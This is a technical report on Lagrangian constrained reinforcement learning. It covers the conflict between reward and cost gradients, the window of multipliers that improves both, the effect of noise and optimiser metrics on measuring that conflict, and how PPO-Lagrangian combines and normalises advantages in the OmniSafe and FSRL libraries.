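# Gradient conflict between reward and safety in Lagrangian constrained reinforcement learning, and the limits of multiplier tuning

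## Constrained reinforcement learning and the Lagrange multiplier

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Constrained reinforcement learning also totals a cost, which represents unsafe behaviour, and aims to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected cost under a set limit. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) mentions examples such as walking robots that must not fall and power systems that must stay stable.

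Lagrangian methods are a popular way to train under such a limit. They multiply the cost by an adjustable weight, called the multiplier, and subtract the result from the reward. During training, they raise the weight when the cost is over the limit and lower it when the cost is under. These methods are easy to add to an existing algorithm, but they go wrong in several ways, partly because the changes in behaviour that raise reward fastest often raise cost too.

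### A robot, a goal and eight hazards

Much of the evidence comes from one family of simulated tasks. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, in which a robot must complete a task in a cluttered space without touching objects it should avoid. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended the suite after one of its software components stopped receiving updates.

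In the PointGoal1 task, a small robot moves on a flat plane, with one actuator for turning and one for driving. It has to reach a goal area, which moves to a new place each time the robot arrives. The robot can drive through the eight circular hazards on the ground, so they don't physically block the short route. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the layout changes at random between episodes, so memorising a route doesn't help.

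A policy maps the robot's sensor readings to a probability for each possible action; here it is a neural network with parameters θ. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, the reward at each step is proportional to how much closer the robot has come to the goal, with a bonus on arrival. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode. In the original Safety Gym, the cost is 1 for each step in a hazard and 0 otherwise. In the graded version on Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom* page, the cost grows as the robot gets nearer the hazard's centre.

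Ray and colleagues left the cost limit to the designer, while Ji and colleagues and Spoor and colleagues both used 25 per episode. Under the 0-or-1 cost, this limit allows the robot to spend an average of 25 out of 1,000 steps in hazards. Under the graded cost, it doesn't correspond to a fixed number of steps, so costs from the two suites aren't directly comparable. Ji and colleagues found that PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that keeps each policy update small), trained on PointGoal1 without a constraint, incurred 1.93 times the limit, or about 48 per episode.

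Suppose a hazard lies directly between the robot and the goal. Driving on brings more reward than the policy's average action in that position, and it also brings more cost. The difference between what an action leads to and what the policy gets on average from the same state is the action's advantage, and there is one advantage for reward, A_r, and one for cost, A_c. The policy gradient turns advantages into a direction in which to change θ. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the two gradients as

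g_r = 1/(1−γ) · E[ A_r(s,a) ∇ log π(a|s) ]

g_c = 1/(1−γ) · E[ A_c(s,a) ∇ log π(a|s) ]

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later steps count for less, and E averages over the states and actions the policy visits. A step along g_r makes actions with a positive reward advantage more likely. In front of the hazard, both gradients push the probability of driving on upward. If the inner product of g_r and g_c is positive over all the states together, a step that raises reward also raises cost, and the gradients are in conflict.

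### The constrained problem and its Lagrangian

The formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state, a reward function, a cost function, a discount factor, a distribution over starting states and a cost limit d. The problem is to find a policy that maximises expected total reward, J_R, subject to J_C ≤ d, where J_C is the policy's expected total cost. A policy that meets the limit is called feasible.

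The limit applies to expected cost, so with a limit of 25, a policy with an average cost of 20 is feasible even if one episode in fifty costs 300. Theory usually discounts the total cost, while Ray and colleagues limit the undiscounted sum over an episode. A robot that incurs a cost of 0.025 per step reaches 25 over 1,000 steps, but its discounted total at γ = 0.99 is only 2.5. Comparing that discounted total with a limit of 25 would understate the policy's episode cost by a factor of ten.

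The Lagrangian folds the constraint into a single expression:

L(θ, λ) = J_R − λ (J_C − d), with λ ≥ 0

If a fixed policy is over the limit, L falls without bound as λ grows. If it is under the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the reward. Maximising over policies after minimising over λ therefore gives back the constrained problem. Training algorithms use the opposite order, min over λ of max over θ, optimising the policy at a given λ and then adjusting λ. At a fixed λ the term λd is constant, so the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward r − λc at each step, and the policy update follows g_r − λ g_c.

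The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d). A descent step of size η, with λ kept from going negative, gives the plain dual update:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d))

With η = 0.01 and a cost of 48 against a limit of 25, each update adds 0.23 to λ, so ten updates add 2.3. If the cost then drops to 20, each update subtracts only 0.05, and λ needs 46 updates to return to its earlier value. The multiplier is in effect a running total of past excess, which is one reason Lagrangian training often oscillates.

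The rule can enforce the limit well. Ray and colleagues found that, on average across 18 Safety Gym environments, adding a Lagrangian penalty to PPO cut the excess over the limit to 2.6 per cent of plain PPO's level and reduced the return to 24 per cent of plain PPO's.

### What holds at the solution

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions describe a point at which no small change of θ can improve reward without breaking the limit. There are four of them:

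- J_C ≤ d: the policy is feasible.
- λ ≥ 0: the multiplier never rewards cost.
- λ (J_C − d) = 0: if the policy is strictly under the limit, λ is zero.
- g_r = λ g_c: the reward gradient is a multiple of the cost gradient.

The last condition must hold because if g_r had a component at right angles to g_c, a small step along that component would raise reward and leave cost unchanged to first order, so the policy would not yet be optimal. Where λ is positive, it equals the length of g_r divided by the length of g_c. This is the rate at which the achievable reward rises as the cost limit is raised.

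When the constraint binds, meaning that it lowers the reward the optimal policy can earn, the condition implies that the two gradients point in exactly the same direction at any solution where they are non-zero. Gradient conflict is complete there, so strong conflict late in training is not by itself evidence of a fault. The KKT conditions are also only local, so a neural-network policy can satisfy them and still earn far less reward than the best feasible policy.

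### Occupancy measures and the duality gap

Swapping the order of min and max can change the optimal value. For any λ, the maximum of L is at least as high as the best feasible reward, because the term −λ(J_C − d) is never negative for a feasible policy. The lowest of these upper bounds may still exceed the true optimum, and the difference is the duality gap. If the gap is not zero, even a perfect search over λ solves a different problem from the one the designer posed.

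CMDPs escape this, and the reason is the occupancy measure, the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state-action pair:

ρ(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

Expected reward and expected cost are linear in ρ. Each is the sum of ρ(s,a) times the reward or cost of that pair, divided by 1−γ. The set of achievable occupancy measures is convex, so any weighted average of two of them is the occupancy measure of some policy. If one policy has a discounted cost of 4.5 and another has 0.5, there is a policy with a cost of 2.5 and a reward halfway between theirs. Written in terms of ρ, the CMDP is a linear program.

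Fan and colleagues use such mixing to show that if every policy that maximises reward without regard to cost exceeds the limit d, then the best feasible policy has a cost of exactly d. A feasible policy with a cost below d cannot be optimal, because mixing in a little of an unconstrained maximiser raises reward and still keeps the cost under d.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero when rewards are bounded and at least one policy is strictly within the limits (Slater's condition). If every policy is plotted as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical, maximising L at a fixed λ means sliding a line of slope λ upward until it last touches the points. If their upper edge had a dent, no line could touch the policies inside it, and no λ could reach a limit that fell there.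 Mixing policies fills in all dents but can leave straight stretches, where one line touches many policies at once. The correct multiplier may therefore fail to identify a policy, a difficulty that *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) addresses.

The theorem covers the standard problem, in which the environment has one fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability is known only to lie in an interval, and the duality gap is not zero. The gap becomes zero when the interval shrinks to a point.

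The larger caveat for someone training a network is that the theorem applies to the set of all policies. Paternain and colleagues extend it to networks that can imitate any policy to within an error ε, with a gap of at most a constant times ε/(1−γ), or 100ε times that constant at γ = 0.99. They concede that the usual networks, which output only the mean and sometimes the variance of an action, are not in general flexible enough to imitate any policy this closely.

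A small duality gap does not make the problem convex in θ. One set of parameters may steer the robot left around a hazard and another right, while the average of the two sets may drive it through the middle. Averaging weights can therefore violate a safety constraint that mixing the two policies' occupancy measures would satisfy. The convergence proof of Paternain and colleagues assumes that the learning algorithm gets close to the best policy at every λ. In their gridworld test, where an agent chooses between a safe and an unsafe bridge, the gap effectively vanished when they solved the inner problem exactly. It shrank more slowly when they took a single policy-gradient step per multiplier update, and in that case the theory guarantees only that it ends up near zero.

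### Why not a fixed penalty

If the right λ exists, a designer could in principle find it once and keep it fixed. Paternain and colleagues show that fixed weights and constraints reach the same set of best trade-offs, so the case for constraints depends on what the designer has to know in advance. OpenAI's 2019 announcement of *Safety Gym* gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is worth the fine. Under a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

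Ray and colleagues also point out that no formula converts a safety requirement into the correct penalty before training, and that a penalty suited to the final policy does not account for safety during training. They add that safety usually has a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further makes the system no safer in any useful sense. A limit on cost expresses this directly, whereas a fixed penalty keeps trading reward for ever smaller reductions in cost. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints across deep learning, attributes the problems with fixed penalties to their solving a surrogate of the constrained problem.

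The λ that a problem needs also depends on the units of reward, so doubling every reward doubles λ but leaves d unchanged. Spoor and colleagues measured how much computation the manual search takes by training PPO at 25 fixed values of λ on each of four navigation tasks, with ten random seeds and ten million steps per run. The best value differed from task to task, and return declined as λ rose above it. The plain dual update needed only a single run per seed to match the best fixed value on two tasks and beat it on the other two.

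Satisfying a constraint does not, however, ensure that the cost function measures the right thing. PointGoal1 also contains a vase, but the cost function does not penalize hitting it, so hitting it repeatedly does not make a policy infeasible.

### Conflict, oscillation and violation

Three problems in Lagrangian training tend to share a name: gradient conflict, oscillation and constraint violation. Gradient conflict occurs at a given policy when g_r and g_c have a positive inner product. Changing λ alters how much of g_c the update subtracts, but not the angle between the two gradients at that policy. Oscillation is the repeated rise and fall of cost and multiplier over many updates, and the rule for updating λ directly affects it. Violation means that a policy's expected cost exceeds d, regardless of the gradients or the training curve.

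A stable multiplier does not guarantee that the cost meets its limit. Spoor and colleagues trained a robot on the Goal1 task with the plain dual update and with a smoother rule that also responds to the current excess cost. With the plain update, the multiplier oscillated but the cost came down to the limit, although 47.3 per cent of the later time steps still violated it. With the smoother rule, the multiplier was steadier but the cost never came down to the limit. The implementation can also affect whether the limit is met. In the comparison by Ji and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian's cost on PointGoal1 ended at 1.50 times the limit in their own implementation and 0.77 times the limit in the older Safety Gym implementation.

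## Measuring the conflict between the reward and cost gradients

The effect of one policy update on reward and cost depends on λ, the lengths of the two gradients and the angle between them. Fan and colleagues use the standard first-order rule: a small step of size α along a direction v changes reward by about α times the inner product of g_r and v, and it changes cost by about α times the inner product of g_c and v. Let p be the inner product of g_r and g_c. For the Lagrangian direction v = g_r − λ g_c, the rule gives

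change in reward ≈ α (|g_r|² − λp)

change in cost ≈ α (p − λ|g_c|²)

If p is negative, reward rises and cost falls at every λ, even at zero. If p is positive, the gradients are in conflict. Cost then falls only if λ is above p/|g_c|², and reward rises only if λ is below |g_r|²/p. Both improve only inside the window

p/|g_c|² < λ < |g_r|²/p

The ratio of the window's upper end to its lower end is |g_r|²|g_c|²/p², which equals 1/cos² of the angle between the gradients, so the window's relative width depends only on that angle. The upper end is four times the lower end at 60 degrees, twice the lower end at 45 degrees, and only 3 per cent higher at 10 degrees. The geometric mean of the two ends is |g_r|/|g_c|, so the gradients' lengths determine where the window lies.

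Each end is also a ratio of reward gained to cost added. The upper end, |g_r|²/p, is the ratio for a step along g_r, and the lower end, p/|g_c|², is the ratio for a step along g_c. Fan and colleagues use the lower ratio to show that a policy strictly under its cost limit can gain reward by letting its cost rise part of the way to the limit. For such a policy, conflict means that more reward is still available within the limit.

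In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) derive the same window in different notation. They put a weight w on the reward gradient and 1 − w on a gradient that lowers risk, so λ corresponds to (1 − w)/w. Their risk measure is a learned estimate of future constraint violations, but the algebra doesn't depend on that.

Hao and colleagues define conflict as a negative inner product because their second gradient lowers risk. Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) presented this conflict as a new problem for the field in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They likewise identify it by an angle above 90 degrees between the gradients. An angle of 150 degrees in that convention is 30 degrees in this report, and the cosine changes sign.

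### A worked example

If a policy has two parameters, with reward gradient g_r = (2, 1) and cost gradient g_c = (2, 0), then |g_r|² = 5, |g_c|² = 4 and p = 4, so the window runs from 1 to 1.25. If the reward gradient is (1, 2) instead, its length is the same, but p falls to 2 and the window runs from 0.5 to 2.5. The table gives the changes in reward and cost per unit of step size.

| λ | Reward, g_r = (2, 1) | Cost, g_r = (2, 1) | Reward, g_r = (1, 2) | Cost, g_r = (1, 2) |
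|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +3 | +2 | +4 | 0 |
| 1.1 | +0.6 | −0.4 | +2.8 | −2.4 |
| 2 | −3 | −4 | +1 | −6 |

When g_r is (2, 1), the angle between the reward and cost gradients is about 27 degrees. A λ of 0.5 increases both reward and cost, and a λ of 2 reduces both. Only a λ close to 1.1 increases reward while reducing cost, and both changes are small. When g_r is (1, 2), the angle is about 63 degrees, and a λ of 2 still improves both. Tuning λ selects a row of the table, but it can't change the gradients themselves.

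The predictions hold only for small steps, and the steps must be much smaller near the edge of the window. Hao and colleagues assume that gradients change by at most L per unit of distance in parameter space. Under that assumption, a step along v is certain to lower cost if α is below 2(λ|g_c|² − p)/(L|v|²). With g_r = (2, 1), this bound is about 0.77/L at λ = 1.1 and 0.08/L at λ = 1.01. A learning rate that works in the middle of the window can therefore raise cost near its lower end.

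### Why the dual update can miss the window

The plain dual update changes λ according to J_C − d. It does not use p or the length of either gradient, so it does not steer λ towards the window.

Suppose each update adds 0.23 to λ, as in the earlier example with a cost of 48. Starting from 0.5, λ moves to 0.73, 0.96, 1.19 and 1.42, and only 1.19 falls in the window between 1 and 1.25. If the window ran from 0.5 to 2.5 instead, the first eight updates would all land inside it. In real training the gradients also change, so the window moves while λ does. Hao and colleagues point out that a fixed weight can end up outside the window for the same reason.

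A λ outside the window can still be appropriate. A policy over the limit may have to give up reward to become feasible, which calls for a λ above the window. If the policy is well under the limit, a λ below the window lets it use the remaining cost allowance. A narrow window is a problem because nearly every λ then sacrifices one objective for the other.

### Conflict at the optimum

At an optimum with a binding constraint, g_r = λ* g_c, where λ* is the correct multiplier. Then p = λ*|g_c|² and |g_r|² = λ*²|g_c|², so both ends of the window equal λ*. When λ = λ*, the first-order changes in reward and cost are both zero. Reward and cost both fall if λ is larger than λ* and rise if it is smaller.

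No algorithm can remove this conflict and still reach the constrained optimum, because the KKT conditions require the reward and cost gradients to be parallel there. In a successful run, the angle between them should therefore shrink as the policy nears the optimum.

The component of g_r perpendicular to g_c, which Fan and colleagues call the tangential reward gradient, is useful to log because its length measures how fast reward can still rise at constant cost. The length is |g_r| times the sine of the angle between the two gradients. In the example, the length is 1 for g_r = (2, 1) and 2 for g_r = (1, 2).

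The tangential part has to be read together with the cost. When it is close to zero, the policy may be a solution if J_C is at the limit. If J_C is far over the limit, the policy satisfies the local optimality conditions for a looser limit, equal to its current cost. Every small step from there that lowers cost also lowers reward, so the designer should expect the return to drop before the policy becomes feasible.

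### Logging the gradients

The measurement needs little more than an extra backward pass, the computation that turns a loss into a gradient:

1. Freeze the policy and collect a batch of episodes with it.
2. Compute the reward advantages and the cost advantages separately, before the code combines them using λ.
3. Run one backward pass with the reward advantages alone and another with the cost advantages alone, on the same batch and without an optimiser step. Keep only the gradients of the policy network.
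4. Log the cosine, both lengths, p, the two ends of the window, the current λ and J_C − d.
5. Repeat with fresh batches from the same frozen policy.

With PPO, the gradients should be measured before the first update on a batch, when the new and old policies are still identical and clipping therefore has no effect. Many implementations also divide advantages by their standard deviation. This changes the length of a gradient and moves the window, but it doesn't change the angle between the gradients. The logged lengths must therefore use the same scaling as the λ logged with them.

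Logging only the cosine leaves out the gradient lengths, which are needed to locate the window of multipliers. A cosine of 0.5 always gives a window whose ends differ by a factor of four, but depending on the lengths, that window might run from 0.1 to 0.4 or from 10 to 40. In *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, Elich and Kirchdorfer (2023) compared networks trained on several tasks with networks trained on one. They found no evidence that conflicting angles are specific to multi-task training, and identified differences in gradient length as the main distinguishing feature.

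### Sampling noise

Policy gradients are estimated by averaging over sampled actions, usually only a few. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) measures how well such estimates agree by computing the same gradient several times from fresh data and averaging the cosines between pairs of estimates. It also compares the estimates with a nearly exact gradient computed from about a million state-action pairs, whereas standard implementations at the time used about 2,000.

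Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, give a formula for the loss of accuracy. They define the noise scale ν as the variance of the gradient estimate from one trajectory, divided by the squared length of the average estimate. With B trajectories in a batch, the expected cosine between the estimated gradient and the true one is roughly

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where c is the cosine that would remain with unlimited data. It is below 1 if the critic, the network that predicts future reward, introduces a bias. Larger batches don't remove that bias, and repeated batches don't reveal it.

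Wei and colleagues measured ν for reward gradients in two simulated control tasks, with episodes of 5 to 200 actions. As episodes got longer, ν rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum, where the agent balances a pole, and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah, where it controls a running robot. At ν = 4,032, an unbiased gradient estimate from 20 episodes would have an expected cosine of only 0.07 with the true gradient. The study used an estimator without a critic and gave the reward only at the end of each episode. Reward gradients may be less noisy in a PPO run with a reward at every step, but the cost gradient could still be very noisy if only a few episodes incur any cost.

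Noise makes conflict look milder than it is. In the earlier example, g_r = (2, 1) and g_c = (2, 0), so the true cosine is 0.89. If ν/B is 4 for both gradients and the two estimates come from separate batches, the measured cosine would be around 0.18. Noise also inflates the squared lengths fivefold, from 5 and 4 to 25 and 20. The window of λ values that improve both objectives would then seem to run from 0.2 to 6.25, but it actually runs from 1 to 1.25. A designer who trusted the logged numbers would conclude that almost any reasonable λ improves both objectives.

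Repeated batches make it possible to correct for this. Two independent estimates of the same gradient have a cosine of about 1/(1 + ν/B), which is 0.2 here. Dividing the measured cosine of 0.18 by the square root of 0.2 × 0.2 recovers a cosine of roughly 0.89. The lengths can be corrected in a similar way, because the inner product of two independent estimates of g_r has expected value |g_r|². If the cosines between repeated estimates are close to zero, the correction is too unstable to use and only more data will help.

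Using one batch for both gradients introduces another error. Each sampled action contributes the same vector, ∇ log π, to both estimates. If actions with a high reward advantage also tend to have a high cost advantage, the noise in the two estimates is correlated, and p is too large on average. A shared batch is still the right choice for examining the next training update, since that update uses the same data. For estimating the underlying angle, it is better to compute g_r and g_c from separate batches.

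*GradAlign* (2026) shows that a repeatable cosine can require a lot of data. It computed cosines between policy gradients for a small language model on mathematics problems, then repeated this with a different random seed. The correlation between the two sets of cosines was 0.30 with 32 samples per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512.

The combined gradient g_r − λ g_c is harder to estimate than either of its parts when the parts nearly cancel. In the example with g_r = (2, 1) and λ = 1.1, g_r has a length of 2.24 and λ g_c a length of 2.2, but their difference has a length of only 1.02. If each part carries independent noise as large as the part itself, the combined noise has a length of about 3.1, three times that of the signal. Restoring the original signal-to-noise ratio would take more than nine times as much data.

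The predicted fall in cost is just as sensitive to estimation error. It is the difference between 4 and 4.4, so overestimating p by 10 per cent eliminates it. Positively correlated noise would partly cancel, making the problem less severe. At the optimum the true difference is zero, so any remaining update is noise.

### The angle depends on the metric

The ordinary inner product gives a change of 0.01 the same weight in every parameter. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each coordinate by a running average of the size of its past gradients. Liu, Saluja and colleagues (2026) prove in *MAdam* that this scaling can reverse the sign of an update's effect on one of several objectives.

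Adam's scaling can change whether a step along the reward gradient raises or lowers cost. For example, let g_r = (2, 1) and g_c = (1, −1). Their inner product is 2 − 1 = 1, so a plain step along g_r raises cost. If Adam divides the first coordinate by 4 and the second by 1, the step becomes (0.5, 1). Its inner product with g_c is −0.5, so the step now lowers cost. Ignoring momentum, dividing each coordinate's contribution to p, |g_r|² and |g_c|² by Adam's scale for that coordinate gives the window under Adam.

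Momentum also makes the update differ from the current gradient. Hattler, Liu and Thuerey (2026) note in *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* that Adam's default setting gives the previous average 90 per cent of the weight and the new gradient 10 per cent. After λ changes, the policy can therefore keep moving for several updates in a direction that suited the old λ. Liu and colleagues show that Adam's scaling also averages over past weights, which further delays the effect of a new λ.

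*Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) therefore measures conflict on the update that the optimiser proposes. In a Lagrangian run, one can do the same by saving θ before and after an update and taking the inner product of the change in θ with g_r and with g_c. If the product is positive for g_r and negative for g_c, the update increased reward and reduced cost to first order. The experiments in these three papers cover problems such as multi-task learning and neural networks that solve physical equations. The algebra also applies to reward and cost, but the size of the effect in constrained reinforcement learning is an open question.

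Natural-gradient methods use another metric, the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly a change in parameters alters the policy's action probabilities. The inner product becomes g_r · F⁻¹g_c, and the angle no longer depends on how the network is parameterised. *KFCPO* (2025) applies the 90-degree test in a natural-gradient method.

Two cosines, or two ratios of gradient lengths, are comparable only if they use the same metric. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) warns that a gradient's length in parameter space may not reflect its effect on behaviour. It proposes considering two hypothetical policies, one updated for reward alone and the other for cost alone, and gauging each objective's effect with the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

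### Averaging over states

Both g_r and g_c are averages over the states the policy visits, so strong conflict in some states can disappear in the average. Suppose the robot spends half its time facing a hazard that blocks the way to the goal. In those states both gradients are (2, 0), because driving on raises both reward and cost. The rest of the time, the hazard is off the route, so swerving into it raises cost and lowers reward. In those states the reward gradient is (−2, 2) and the cost gradient is again (2, 0).

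The averages are g_r = (0, 1) and g_c = (2, 0). Their inner product is zero, so the logged angle would be 90 degrees, indicating no conflict, although the gradients are parallel in half of the states and 135 degrees apart in the rest. The average still correctly predicts how a small update changes total reward and total cost. It doesn't show that the robot faces a hard trade-off in front of hazards, or that elsewhere it could become safer while also gaining reward.

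Splitting the batch can show where the reward and cost gradients conflict. In PointGoal1, a designer could compute both gradients separately for states near a hazard and for all other states, and log the cosine between them for each group. Both groups need enough samples, since each uses only part of the batch. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) test for conflict in each state, using gradients with respect to the action instead of θ.

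### Published measurements

Very few papers report the angle between g_r and g_c during PPO-Lagrangian or SAC-Lagrangian training. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) reports the angles between the policy update and each gradient, which is a different quantity. The argument that conflict hampers Lagrangian training therefore relies mostly on the geometry and on how well competing algorithms perform. There is no established normal range for judging a cosine of, say, 0.3 on PointGoal1.

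The nearest evidence comes from other pairs of objectives. *CORD* (2026) reports gradients from a language model trained to shop on a simulated website with two losses, one for reinforcement learning and one for distillation (imitating a second model). Training should reduce both losses, so a negative cosine between their gradients means conflict. The cosine was negative in 1,322 of 2,741 mini-batches, or 48.2 per cent. Two unrelated, noisy gradients would also have a negative cosine about half the time, so the count is a poor measure of how much real conflict there was.

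Even an accurate count of gradient conflicts may predict performance poorly. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) reports the percentage of conflicting gradient pairs in each epoch of training with fixed, equal weights, and this percentage did not correlate well with model performance. A high cosine is therefore a reason to check the cost, the tangential reward gradient and where λ lies relative to the window before changing the algorithm.

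## How PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian combine the two gradients

PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian both move the policy along a version of g_r − λ g_c, but neither normally computes the two gradients separately. PPO-Lagrangian gives each sampled action a reward advantage and a cost advantage, merges them into one number and runs a single backward pass. SAC-Lagrangian learns one function for future reward and another for future cost, and differentiates their weighted difference. *OmniSafe* (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, includes both, and in its code the weight on cost in an update often differs from the λ in the training log.

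### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

PPO is an on-policy algorithm, which means that it trains on data from the current policy and then discards them. In OmniSafe, an iteration has six steps:

1. Run the current policy for a fixed number of steps and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Compute a reward advantage and a cost advantage for every recorded action, using two critics. One critic predicts future reward from a state and the other predicts future cost.
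3. Estimate J_C by averaging the total cost of recent episodes.
4. Update λ from the difference between this estimate and the limit d.
5. Shuffle the data and split them into small batches. On each batch, fit both critics to the recorded outcomes, combine the two advantages using the new λ, and take one clipped policy step.
6. Go through the data again until the passes run out or the policy has changed by more than a set amount, measured by the KL divergence.

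OmniSafe's cost estimate lags behind the policy because it averages the 50 most recent episodes. An example PointGoal1 configuration in OmniSafe's guide, *Lagrangian Methods*, collects 2,048 steps per iteration, or about two 1,000-step episodes, so the average covers about 25 iterations. If the policy's cost dropped at once from 48 to 20, the average would stay above a limit of 25 for about 20 more iterations, so the plain dual update would keep raising λ. With 20 episodes per iteration, the average would fall below the limit in the third iteration.

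The user also chooses the optimiser that updates λ. In OmniSafe, plain gradient descent reproduces the plain dual update. Adam rescales the gradient, so a steady excess of 2 over the cost limit raises λ about as fast as a steady excess of 23. OmniSafe also accepts an upper bound on λ. If the correct multiplier is above that bound, the policy can stay over the cost limit indefinitely while λ remains at the bound.

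Because λ changes before the policy does, a constraint violation in the newest episodes already affects the policy updates that use those episodes. The guide's text instead puts the multiplier update after the policy updates, which would delay the response by one iteration.

### How opposing advantages cancel

For each sampled action, OmniSafe computes the combined advantage

A = (A_r − λ A_c) / (1 + λ)

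The policy gradient is linear in the advantage, so before any clipping or normalisation, a step that uses A follows (g_r − λ g_c)/(1 + λ) and needs only one backward pass.

Suppose the robot faces a hazard on the way to the goal and its policy chooses among four actions with equal probability. The table gives invented advantages for each action and the combined advantage at four values of λ. An action becomes more likely if its combined advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

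| Action | A_r | A_c | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through the hazard | +3 | +2 | +3 | +0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Skirt its edge | +1 | 0 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Go well around it | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Stop | −3 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −0.6 | +0.2 |

When an action's reward and cost advantages have the same sign, its update changes direction as λ passes A_r/A_c. For driving through the hazard, this ratio is 1.5, so training makes the action more likely when λ is below 1.5 and less likely when λ is above it. At exactly 1.5, the action contributes nothing to the gradient, even though it has the largest effect on both reward and cost.

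Near such a crossing, estimation errors can change the sign of the combined advantage. If each advantage estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the combined error at λ = 1.5 has a standard deviation of about 0.72, which is larger than every entry in the λ = 1.5 column. Without the cost term, the error would have a standard deviation of 1, but the advantages would be as large as 3.

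A λ above 3 makes stopping more likely. The robot then learns to stand still in front of hazards, which keeps its cost low but earns no reward. At λ = 4, taking a wide path around the hazard still has the highest combined advantage. As λ grows further, reward matters less, and stopping and taking the wide path approach a tie because they have the same cost advantage.

The same λ applies in every state. Elsewhere in the arena, cutting across the corner of a hazard might have a reward advantage of +3 and a cost advantage of only +0.5, so its combined advantage changes sign at λ = 6. A λ of 4 would discourage driving through the first hazard but still encourage cutting the corner. This is the right behaviour for a limit on total cost, because the policy incurs cost where it gains the most reward per unit of cost. It would be wrong if the designer wanted the agent to avoid every hazard equally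 strictly.

### The division by 1 + λ

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* explains that dividing by 1 + λ stops a large λ from changing the parameters too much and destabilising learning. The division gives reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), which add up to 1. At λ = 1, both weights are 0.5. At λ = 9, reward has a weight of 0.1 and cost has 0.9.

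The division changes the length of the update but not its direction. For the earlier gradients g_r = (2, 1) and g_c = (2, 0), the unscaled update at λ = 9 has length 16, while the rescaled one has length 1.6. The rescaled update can never be longer than the longer of the two gradients, but it can be much shorter. At λ = 1.1, cancellation reduces the length to 1.02, and the division reduces it further to 0.49.

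Adam's scaling cancels most of this effect when λ is steady. The rescaling therefore matters mainly when λ changes faster than Adam's running averages, or when the code does not divide every part of the loss by 1 + λ.

PPO's entropy bonus is such a part. Many implementations add a small bonus for random actions so that the policy keeps exploring. OmniSafe adds this bonus after combining the advantages and doesn't divide it by 1 + λ. At λ = 9, the reward term has a tenth of its original weight but the bonus keeps its full weight, so the bonus counts ten times as much relative to reward as it did at λ = 0. A designer who sees the policy become more random as λ rises should check the entropy coefficient before attributing this to the multiplier.

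The rescaling also makes the policy less sensitive to λ at high values. Raising λ from 0 to 1 increases the weight on cost from 0 to 0.5, but raising λ from 9 to 10 increases the weight only from 0.9 to 0.91. The weight also falls slowly when λ starts high. With η = 0.01 and a cost of 20 against a limit of 25, the plain dual update takes 160 iterations to bring λ from 9 to 1, and the weight on cost stays at or above 0.8 for the first 100. *Responsive Safety* suggests controlling the weight u = λ/(1 + λ) directly, but leaves the experiment to future work.

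### Normalisation changes the effective weight

PPO implementations usually normalise advantages so that one learning rate suits many tasks. OmniSafe's data buffer treats the two kinds differently. When both of its normalisation options are on, it subtracts the mean from the reward advantages and divides them by their standard deviation, σ_r. From the cost advantages it only subtracts the mean. The numerator of the combined advantage becomes, apart from the means,

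A_r/σ_r − λ A_c = (A_r − λσ_r A_c)/σ_r

The effective weight on cost, in the original units of reward and cost, is therefore λσ_r. If σ_r falls from 2 to 0.5 during training, a constant λ of 3 gives an effective weight of 6 at the start and 1.5 at the end, a fourfold drop that doesn't appear in the logged value of λ.

The PPO-Lagrangian implementation in FSRL, another open-source library, can instead divide each kind of advantage by its own standard deviation, which gives an effective weight of λσ_r/σ_c. With σ_r = 0.5 and σ_c = 0.1, a multiplier of 1 has an effective weight of 0.5 in OmniSafe and 5 in FSRL. If the robot rarely touches a hazard, σ_c is small, and dividing by it amplifies both the cost signal and the noise in it.

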